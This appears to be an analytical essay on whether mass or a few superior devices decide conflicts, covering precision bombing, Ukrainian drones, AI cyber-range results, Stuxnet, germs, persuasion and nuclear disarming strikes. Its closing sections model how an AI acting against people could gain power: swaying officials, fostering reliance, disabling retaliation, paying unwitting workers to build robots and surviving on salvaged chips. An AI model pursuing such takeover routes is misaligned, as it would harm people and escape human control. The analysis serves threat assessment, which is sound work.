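Some analysts have estimated the exponent from battle data instead of fixing it at one or two. MacKay reports one such analysis of a range of battles, whose results imply an exponent of 0.7. If that exponent held, 100 units would need to be only five times as effective to match 1,000. But the best-fitting values vary so much between battles that MacKay considers these formulas of little use for predicting any one battle. The historical record therefore gives no good reason to assume that strength always grows with the square of numbers. The laws are more useful for working out what would happen if a large force could, or could not, use all its units at once.

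MacKay describes a case in which a few greatly superior units in a crowd of enemies always have something to shoot at, while most of the crowd can't get at them. Suppose 100 such units, each 30 times as effective, face 1,000 opponents. By the time the small force is down to 50, only about 220 opponents are left. Even if every survivor on both sides could fire from then on, the small force would win with about 29 units left, despite having less than a third of the superiority that the square law requires.

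### Precision bombing in 1991

The Gulf War of 1991 is the usual evidence that precise weapons let a few units do the work of many. The aircraft most often cited is the F-117, a bomber that is hard for radar to detect and carries two laser-guided bombs. *Air Force Performance in Operation Desert Storm*, an Air Force white paper republished by PBS's Frontline, states that F-117s made up 2.5% of the attack aircraft in the region on the first day and hit over 31% of the targets. According to an Air Force record on GulfLINK (1996), they scored 1,600 direct hits in 1,300 sorties without a loss. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, claims in *F-117 Nighthawk Fast Facts* (2019) that they flew 2% of combat sorties and hit 40% of strategic targets.

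Congress asked its audit agency, the General Accounting Office, to check such claims. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that about a third of the F-117's reported hits lacked supporting video or conflicted with other records. It estimated that between 55% and 80% of the bombs dropped hit their targets. But the aircraft released bombs on only 75% of planned strikes, so a planned strike had a 41% to 60% chance of hitting its target. On the first night, crews reported hitting 21 of their 37 assigned targets. The white paper's 31% probably counts targets attacked rather than targets hit.

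The maker of the bombs' guidance system advertised "one target, one bomb". GAO examined 20 targets, mostly bunkers, aircraft shelters and bridges, and found that aircraft had dropped at least two bombs on each, with an average of four and a maximum of ten. The Defense Department replied that targets this strong usually take more than one bomb, and GAO agreed. Aircraft also wasted some bombs because of poor information. At one Iraqi airfield, they hit a bunker with at least seven bombs, although video showed that the third and fourth had already done the necessary damage.

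At four bombs per target, an air force needs 400 bombs for 100 targets, rather than the 100 the slogan implies. That is still far fewer than earlier wars required. A former Secretary of the Air Force claimed that hitting a target the size of an aircraft shelter could take 9,000 bombs in the Second World War and 300 in Vietnam. If he was right, four bombs per target is a 75-fold improvement on Vietnam and more than a 2,000-fold improvement on the Second World War.

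The campaign as a whole was large. The United States sent about 1,600 combat aircraft, which flew some 40,000 attack sorties over 43 days, with another 50,000 sorties in support. Unguided weapons made up 92% of the munitions used, and GAO thought it would have been difficult or impossible to achieve the same results with relatively few guided ones. Price was one reason most of the weapons were unguided. A laser-guided bomb cost more than $30,000 and an unguided one $649, so four guided bombs cost as much as about 190 unguided ones.

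Air Force generals also overstated how much support the F-117 saved. They told Congress that eight F-117s and two tankers could do the work of 32 ordinary bombers and 43 supporting aircraft. GAO found that F-117s sometimes had help from radar-jamming planes as well, and that the ordinary bombers had considerably fewer escorts after the first week. GAO also gave little weight to the F-117's lack of losses, because the planes flew only at night and at medium altitude, conditions in which few aircraft of any type were lost or damaged.

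GAO also argued that expensive aircraft had not proved generally more capable than cheap ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* said that worse military advice was hard to imagine. A critic named Frostic made a better objection, reported in The Spokesman-Review. He said the complex weapons had faced the toughest defences, so nobody could fairly compare them with older ones. This is a valid objection to the ranking of aircraft, but it does not change the number of bombs dropped on each target.

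Precision has since spread to much smaller and cheaper weapons. *Beast in the Machine* (Dougherty, 2026) estimates that going from unguided weapons to "one shot, one kill" makes a weapon 100 to 1,000 times as lethal. An aircraft that once carried four 500-pound bombs to attack armoured vehicles could instead carry eighty 25-pound bombs and aim each at a weak point.

He also expects armies to respond by dispersing and hiding, which could cancel much of the saving. Suppose an army has 100 large targets to destroy with single-use weapons that succeed one time in 100, so it needs 10,000 weapons. If guidance raises the success rate to one in two, it needs only 200. But if the enemy then replaces each large target with 50 small ones, the army needs 10,000 again.

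### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's war with Russia shows how many precise weapons an army can use up. The most common is the first-person-view drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies into a target using video from its onboard camera. Ukraine's defence ministry bought about 1.5 million in 2024 and planned to buy around 4.5 million in 2025, or more than 12,000 a day.

In early 2025, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach a target, depending on the pilot and the part of the front. At that rate, it takes between two and a half and five drones on average to get one through, and the one that arrives may not do enough damage. Even so, the researchers credited small drones with 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed.

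Ukraine needs millions of drones mainly because there are so many targets. The front is about 1,000 kilometres long, and a drone is cheap enough to use against a single lorry or soldier. Russia also replaces many of its losses, so the number of targets, T, keeps growing while the war lasts. Ukraine's shortage of artillery shells added to the demand, since drones took over some of the artillery's work. A failure rate of 80% only multiplies the number needed by five, so it can't by itself explain a demand for millions.

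Radio jamming accounts for many of the failures. Scharre, in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a talk he gave in 2024 after visiting Ukraine, noted that pilots controlled most of the drones remotely, so the drones depended completely on the communications link. Both armies have since adopted drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect, but the cable limits how far they can fly. Another workaround is software that steers the drone over the last stretch of its flight.

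Expensive weapons have suffered from jamming too. Excalibur is an American artillery shell guided by satellite navigation. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in 2024 that it hit 70% of its targets when Ukraine first used it but only 6% six weeks later. If so, the number of shells needed per hit rose from about 1.4 to about 17. Ukraine could respond to jamming by changing its cheap drones every few weeks, but Excalibur takes years to redesign and comes in small batches.

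### RAND's case for quantity

The RAND report on AI and future warfare predicts that AI will strengthen the case for large numbers of weapons. It concludes that American forces should use AI in ways that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience", as quoted by the MIT Security Studies Program. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, the researchers reason that AI-controlled aircraft need no pilot training, life support or cockpit, so an air force could store them for years and treat them more like missiles.

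ScienceBlog illustrates the argument with 300 excellent robotic fighters against 950 cheaper ones. It reports that the better fighters can kill nine enemies for each fighter they lose, yet the cheaper force still wins "every time". These claims can't both be right. If the better fighters kept up that nine-to-one exchange throughout the battle, they could destroy 2,700 opponents, nearly three times as many as they face. The cheaper force wins only under the square law, where fighters that are nine times as effective achieve a nine-to-one exchange only when the two sides are equal in number.

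| | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the 300 better fighters | 9 × 300² = 810,000 | 9 × 300 = 2,700 |
| Strength of the 950 cheaper ones | 950² = 902,500 | 950 |
| Winner | Cheaper force, 304 left | Better force, 194 left |
| Cheaper fighters needed for a draw | 900 | 2,700 |
| Cost of that many, compared with the 300 | 0.6 times | 1.9 times |

The last row uses another figure from the same account, that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. At that price, buying more of the cheaper aircraft is good value under the square law but wastes money under the linear law. Even under the square law, the cheaper force has only 50 more aircraft than it needs for a draw, so luck could easily reverse the result in a real battle.

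The nine-to-one advantage comes from comparing the Me 262 with the American P-51D fighter it met in 1945. The RAND researchers apparently think no side can expect a much larger advantage over a sophisticated opponent. One pair of aircraft is weak evidence for such a limit, and people who expect a superintelligence to invent decisive weapons would reject it. Under the square law, if 4.7 cheap aircraft cost as much as one expensive aircraft, the cheap ones are the better buy until the expensive one is more than about 22 times as effective (4.7 squared). If a superintelligence designed a fighter 100 times as effective, a force of them would beat a cheap force that cost the same, unless the opponent could also use AI to improve its cheap fighters or had automated factories to make them for less.

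### Distant and hidden targets

A cheap force gets the benefit of the square law only if most of it arrives together. Small drones carry little fuel, and airfields or ships can launch only so many aircraft at once. If the 950 cheaper fighters have to come in five waves of 190, their total strength falls to a fifth, about 180,000, and the 300 better fighters destroy them all while losing only 36. Arriving together is harder over longer distances, and an aircraft with enough fuel to fly 2,000 kilometres and stay in the fight is no longer very cheap.

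Some targets are too strong for small weapons. Dozens of grenades will not open a bunker that takes four 2,000-pound bombs. Dougherty's answer is better aim, and in 1991 an F-117 did wreck the Iraqi air defence headquarters by putting one bomb down its central ventilation shaft. A strike like that requires knowing where the shaft is.

A lack of information also hampered the coalition's hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. Although its forces had stealth aircraft, guided bombs and complete control of the air, GAO could not confirm that they had destroyed a single launcher. The coalition bombed fewer than 15% of Iraq's nuclear facilities because planners did not know about the others. Better bombs, or more of them, would have made little difference against these targets.

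AI could help an attacker find such targets, but the RAND researchers think it could also help the other side hide them. They imagine software that manages large numbers of decoys, fakes radio traffic and moves troops while satellites are out of view. No known method is guaranteed to quickly combine reports from many sensors into one reliable picture, and the researchers note that even a superintelligence can't analyse information it doesn't have.

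Decoys protect launchers best against an attacker with few weapons. With 200 missiles that work half the time, an attacker who fires two at each of 100 launchers destroys about 75. If the defender adds 900 convincing decoys, the same 200 missiles destroy about ten launchers. The attacker would need 2,000 missiles to destroy 75 again. Having more weapons can therefore help against hidden targets if the attacker knows roughly where they are and can reach them.

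Ukraine has shown one way for cheap weapons to reach distant targets. On 1 June 2025 its security service used 117 small drones to attack Russian air bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The drones could fly only about 1% of that distance, so agents hid them in lorries and had them driven close to the bases. American officials estimated that the attack hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. Ukraine's president said the operation took more than 18 months to prepare. It also depended on the bombers standing in the open at bases that anyone could find on a satellite photograph, and the same drones could not have harmed a submarine at sea.

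## Which AI-made technologies could work in small numbers

People who expect a superintelligence to win with few resources often have in mind something like software or a contagious germ, or a way to disarm a nuclear power before it can retaliate. Ukraine spent 18 months getting 117 drones close enough to Russian airfields to use them. Software can cross the same distance in seconds, and a contagious germ spreads from person to person.

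### Stuxnet and NotPetya

An attacker can copy a program for almost nothing, so a lack of computing power, access to the target's network, or unpatched vulnerabilities is more likely to limit an attack than a lack of copies.

The best-known software attack on machinery is Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), Albright, Brannan and Walrond found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and thought Stuxnet was a plausible cause.

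If they were right, one computer program wrecked about a ninth of the plant's centrifuges. American officials told the journalist David Sanger that the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, but other experts doubted this because enrichment had recovered steadily. By 2013 Iran had more than 15,000 centrifuges of the same type at Natanz, so Stuxnet at most delayed the programme.

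Stuxnet also took far more effort than writing one program. The plant's control systems were not on the internet, so somebody had to carry the software in. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment, and The New York Times reported that they had rehearsed the attack on similar centrifuges in Israel. Once security companies found Stuxnet in 2010 and published how it worked, every copy lost its value at the same time, whereas an enemy that captures one missile does not disable the others.

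A less carefully aimed program can do much wider damage. Russian military intelligence released NotPetya in Ukraine in June 2017, and it spread to companies around the world, causing about $10 billion of damage by an American government estimate. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, which took about ten days. Each repaired computer adds to T again in the formula N = T / (p × k), so an attacker who wants to keep a country's systems down for months must keep finding new ways in.

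### What the British network tests measured

AI could make those new ways in much easier to find. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures this with *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks for a model to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A later version solved it in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and solved a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

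AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. It has stronger security and, unlike earlier ranges, no weak path deliberately left for the models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
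| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on a UK cybersecurity test took just over five hours and cost about $50, while its median run took almost three times as long. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives the fastest time as the time the model needed.

At the median price, a thousand such attacks would cost $168,000, about as much as five of the laser-guided bombs used in 1991, without adjusting for inflation. Computing power would not limit a large AI company either. A median run used 73.1 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so 10,000 runs would use about 730 billion. Google said in October 2025 that its services processed 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or more than 40 trillion a day. Much smaller models processed many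 of those tokens, so the comparison overstates the computing power available for attacks, but the margin is large.

The success rate is less certain than the perfect scores suggest. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true rate as low as about 78%. More importantly, all the runs attacked the same network, so they show only that the model can break into that network repeatedly. A thousand real companies would each have a different network, and nobody has measured how many of those the model could break into.

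The test also left out much of what protects a real network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the range had automated protection but no people or AI responding to the attack, and one important Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. The network was small and ran entirely on the fictional company's own premises, while most real organisations rely partly on cloud services. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* stresses this error, because breaking into a network is a different problem from taking it over once inside.

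Some of these omissions matter less here than for an ordinary criminal. Safeguards restrain a company's customers, but a government that controlled the model could turn them off, and an AI acting for itself might not have them. The lack of defenders matters more. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who said the results gave no evidence that a model could evade "a capable security operations team". He added that the simulated network might still be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves.

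Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, had similar results. It found that the model could consistently discover and exploit serious weaknesses, but it recorded no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra scored 52% on tasks that involved evading detection, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Because these scores are nearly equal, Astra's large gain on the Zero Energy range, which Sol failed every time, seems to have come from other skills.

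A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" risk level for cyber capability if it passes either of two tests. It can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy comes closer to the second test. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are at the Critical level. That need not contradict Irregular, since "hardened" covers everything from a well-run office network to the systems that control missiles.

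### Attacks on governments in late 2026

So far, real attacks with AI tools have caused disruption lasting days or weeks. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that an attack the Commission noticed on 22 October 2026 disrupted payroll, leave requests and other personnel systems for more than ten days. According to Politico, the attackers used ARTEX, a hacking platform that anyone can download.

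A month later an attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and most working-age benefits. The prime minister said that the attackers had used AI but did not explain how (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Payments continued, but the department had taken its online services down as a precaution, and they were still down on 1 December. Much of the disruption in both cases came from the defenders' choice to disconnect systems, so the length of an outage partly reflects how cautious they were.

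The NCSC has seen a marked rise in such attacks since September 2026. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that, according to the NCSC, the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary hackers lacked. The attacks became faster, more persistent and cheaper. Because the number of attempts rose, this fits the view that large numbers are decisive at least as well as the view that a few devices are enough, although these attacks can be multiplied without factories.

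A lead in this field may also be short. Haigh said that models anyone can download trail the best ones by four to six months, and he expected them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. Defenders could use the same models to find weaknesses in their own systems. A state that relied on a software advantage would have to use it within months. Stuxnet's history suggests that a single attack would only delay an opponent unless something else followed it.

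### Germs that spread by themselves

For a contagious germ, it makes sense to count each release as one unit, because the germ multiplies by infecting new hosts. In 1952 a French doctor introduced the rabbit disease myxomatosis on his walled estate to get rid of the rabbits there. Within about two years it had killed most of the wild rabbits in France and spread to Britain. No single bomb or missile has had a comparable effect. However, the doctor had wanted to clear only his estate and could not keep the disease inside it.

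A government would have the same difficulty. In Schelling's account, coercion works only if the victim believes that giving in will prevent further pain, and nobody can call back an epidemic after the other side surrenders. The disease would probably also reach the attacker's own people and allies. The attacker could try to vaccinate them first, but that would take hundreds of millions of doses, even though the weapon itself needs only one release. It would be hard to give that many doses without raising suspicion.

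A contagious germ is therefore a poor weapon for a state that wants to dominate others. It would be more attractive to a group that wanted destruction for its own sake, or to an AI with no body to infect. Even then, it might not kill everyone. Some French rabbits survived, and over the following decades rabbits became more resistant and the virus became milder. Unlike rabbits, people can also isolate themselves and develop treatments.

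A germ that needs only a few releases can still be hard to make. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, tried several biological attacks in the early 1990s, but none of them killed anyone.

The best experiment on whether AI lowers this barrier is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks. All of them could use the internet, and some could also use AI chatbots. The main measure was how many people completed the core tasks, and the groups did not differ significantly. Roughly four people (5.2%) succeeded with AI and five (6.6%) without. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks,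 but these differences were not statistically significant either.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It also used models well over a year old, and no published laboratory trial seems to have repeated it with 2026 models. The novices' failure rate may be the more informative result for assessing a superintelligence. Most of them couldn't finish even with good written advice, which suggests that they lacked practical skill as well as knowledge. An AI would need to hire experts, deceive them or run a laboratory with robots, and the trial did not test any of these.

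### Swaying people and controlling a state

A persuasive AI needs no laboratory, and each conversation it has counts as one unit. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from AISI and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is better evidence than a change of opinion on a questionnaire, because donating costs the giver money. But a donation is a small and legal favour, and an official who would give ten pounds to charity at an AI's request would probably still refuse to give it a password.

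Small shifts in opinion can change who governs. A combined margin of about 78,000 votes in three states decided the 2016 American presidential election. Each voter who changes sides moves the margin by two, so about 39,000 changed votes would have reversed the result. If one conversation in 20 changed a vote, reversing the result would have taken about 780,000 conversations, which software could handle far more easily than human canvassers could.

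The real number would be higher, since persuasion fades. In an earlier experiment, Hackenburg and his colleagues found that about two-fifths of a chatbot's effect remained after a month. On that basis, an AI that talked to voters a month before the election would need nearly two million conversations. It would also need that many undecided or wavering people willing to talk to it. The other party could use an AI too.

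Winning an election gives a government much less than full control of a state, because it would still face courts, a civil service, the press and another election. To rule without these constraints, it would need soldiers and officials to follow its orders for years, and they hear from colleagues and families as well as from an AI.

An AI might instead concentrate on a few powerful people. Average effects from experiments are much less useful here, because a campaign can ignore the voters it fails to persuade, while a plot may depend on particular generals or ministers, any of whom could report it. If a plan needs ten specific people, and each has an independent 80% chance of going along, the chance that all ten do is 11%. The odds improve if the AI can choose from hundreds of candidates and approach the most receptive first. Cortés did something closer to this when he recruited allies among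 the Aztecs' enemies.

An AI might be more likely to gain political power through routine reliance than through persuasion. If officials consulted the same AI every day and it was usually right, they could get used to following its advice. Employees also often obey instructions from a computer system without asking who wrote them. One model could then influence a whole government, but only after the government had adopted it widely, which takes time. Hackenburg's experiments provide little evidence about this route.

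### What it takes to disarm a nuclear state

None of these methods removes an opponent's nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* holds that a decisive advantage must defeat nuclear retaliation, because deterrence can protect even a state that would lose the war. In its example, the United States might win an all-out war with China but is not willing to risk a major American city to do so. The paper also holds that the leap in capability must be very fast, because other states could match a gradual one or interfere before it was complete.

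The paper accepts the assumptions of people who favour a race and argues that those assumptions make the race dangerous. It doesn't try to prove that a superintelligence could meet these conditions. If rivals believed that an American project would cancel their deterrent, they would have good reason to attack its data centres and chip factories before it succeeded. They might use conventional or cyber weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

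One way to defeat retaliation is to shoot down the warheads. Suppose an opponent launches 200 warheads and the defence has a 99% chance of stopping each one. The chance that none gets through is 0.99^200, or about 13%, and on average two get through. For a 90% chance that none gets through, the defence must have a 0.9^(1/200), or about 99.95%, chance of stopping each warhead.

| Warheads launched | Chance that none gets through if the defence stops 99% | Rate needed for a 90% chance |
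|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 99.5% |
| 200 | 13% | 99.95% |
| 1,700 | About 1 in 26 million | 99.994% |

Britain has a little over 200 warheads in total, and Russia has about 1,700 deployed. The top row could represent what is left of a 200-warhead arsenal after a first strike has destroyed 90% of it. An attacker would therefore gain a great deal by combining a first strike with a missile defence.

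A defence can reach these rates by firing several interceptors at each warhead. If each interceptor works half the time and they succeed or fail independently, 11 per warhead give an interception rate of 99.95%. Defending against 200 warheads would then take 2,200 interceptors, or 22,000 if every warhead travels with nine convincing decoys. For years the United States has kept 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, enough for four warheads at this rate.

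Missile defence is a task for mass production. Aschenbrenner, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, suggests thousands of interceptors for each missile, which would depend on automated factories. Stopping 200 missiles would then take at least 400,000 interceptors. But the interceptors might all rely on the same radars or software. If there is a 10% chance that a shared fault disables the whole system, the chance of stopping every warhead can't rise above 90%, however many interceptors are built. The opponent could also avoid the defence by using cruise missiles or smuggling bombs in by ship.

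Disabling the people and systems that order a launch seems to need much less. Amadori and colleagues list cyberweapons among possible AI-enabled weapons that might completely disable an opponent's ability to retaliate. Suppose a valid order could come from any of 30 places. If an attack on each has a 99% chance of working, the chance of silencing all 30 is 74%, compared with 13% for 200 targets. But a 90% chance of complete success still requires about 99.65% at each place. Reducing the number of targets from 200 to 30 saves many weapons, but every attack must still succeed.

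Nuclear states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. Every British prime minister writes sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" to help launch its missiles after such an attack. Rendall and colleagues treat this system as a precedent for automated launch decisions, which they think might attract weaker states that feel they are falling behind. If a state automated its launch decisions, an attack on its command system could trigger the retaliation that the attack was meant to prevent.

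The attacker could look for the weapons themselves instead. Rendall and colleagues mention the fear that AI might find submarines and mobile launchers. The new technology would locate the targets, and the attacker would destroy them with existing missiles and torpedoes. Britain usually has only one missile submarine on patrol, so a state that could track it reliably, and strike the others in port, would need very few weapons. Against Russia or the United States, it would have to find several submarines at the same moment, along with hundreds of silos and mobile launchers.

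Nobody could rehearse any of this against the real target. An attacker can test an interceptor on a dummy warhead, but if it tested a cyberattack on an actual command system, the defender might notice and fix the flaw. The attacker would have to rely on an estimate of whether the attack would work, and could lose its cities if the estimate was wrong. A superintelligence might make much better estimates than people can, but the attacking government would need to trust them.

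Even without an attack, governments could misjudge each other's abilities. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. A state might enter a crisis without knowing that an opponent had already compromised its systems, and both sides might expect to win. A government could launch early even if its fear of a disarming strike was mistaken.

### Destroying opponents and replacing them

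A government that disarmed its rivals would still have its own engineers, miners and power workers, but an AI that acted against people in general would not. People make the chips it runs on, repair the buildings that house them and operate the plants that supply its electricity. If it killed or scattered those people, it would soon be short of power.

The amount of work to replace is large. About 400,000 people work in electricity generation and supply in the United States. If a robot can work three times as many hours as a person, as Davidson and Hadshar assume, about 130,000 robots could work the same hours. An AI would need electricity only for its own computers and factories, so it could manage with far fewer robots. But it would also need people or machines to mine, transport, build and repair. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has more than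 80,000 employees and depends on thousands of suppliers.

An AI could keep running for some time on existing chips. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and the AI could not replace any, half would still work after six and a half years. Solar panels last for decades. With a modest number of capable robots, an AI could perhaps survive on what people had left behind, salvaging parts to build more robots.

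Whether a few robots could build more robots from scrap depends mainly on chips. Today's supply chains are complicated partly because companies want to make huge numbers of chips at low cost, and an AI might accept simpler machines that made them slowly. But each robot built from scrap might be less precise than the last, and the original robots would be wearing out. If there were only one robot, a single accident could end the effort. A thousand would offer some protection against bad luck, and one large factory may soon have that many. Nobody has shown how many would be enough.

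An AI could avoid this gamble by building its robots first, but other governments could see the factories and attack them early. Very small self-replicating machines would solve the problem if they are possible, since they could multiply quickly and out of sight. That is partly why they appear so often in accounts of a sudden takeover.

An AI could also get the labor and industry it lacks through human cooperation. It could pay people to run power stations and, as Karnofsky imagines, to build robots without knowing their purpose. It might take control of one country and use its workers and industry, though rivals would then have time to notice. Either way, the AI would have to avoid a germ attack or nuclear war that killed most people. A few devices could start one, but it would also remove the only workforce able to supply the AI with new chips.

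An AI would not face this limit if it didn't care about its own survival and its goal needed only a brief burst of destruction. It could act as soon as it had the means, even without robots. Most goals take longer to achieve, and an AI pursuing one would have to keep its power stations running.
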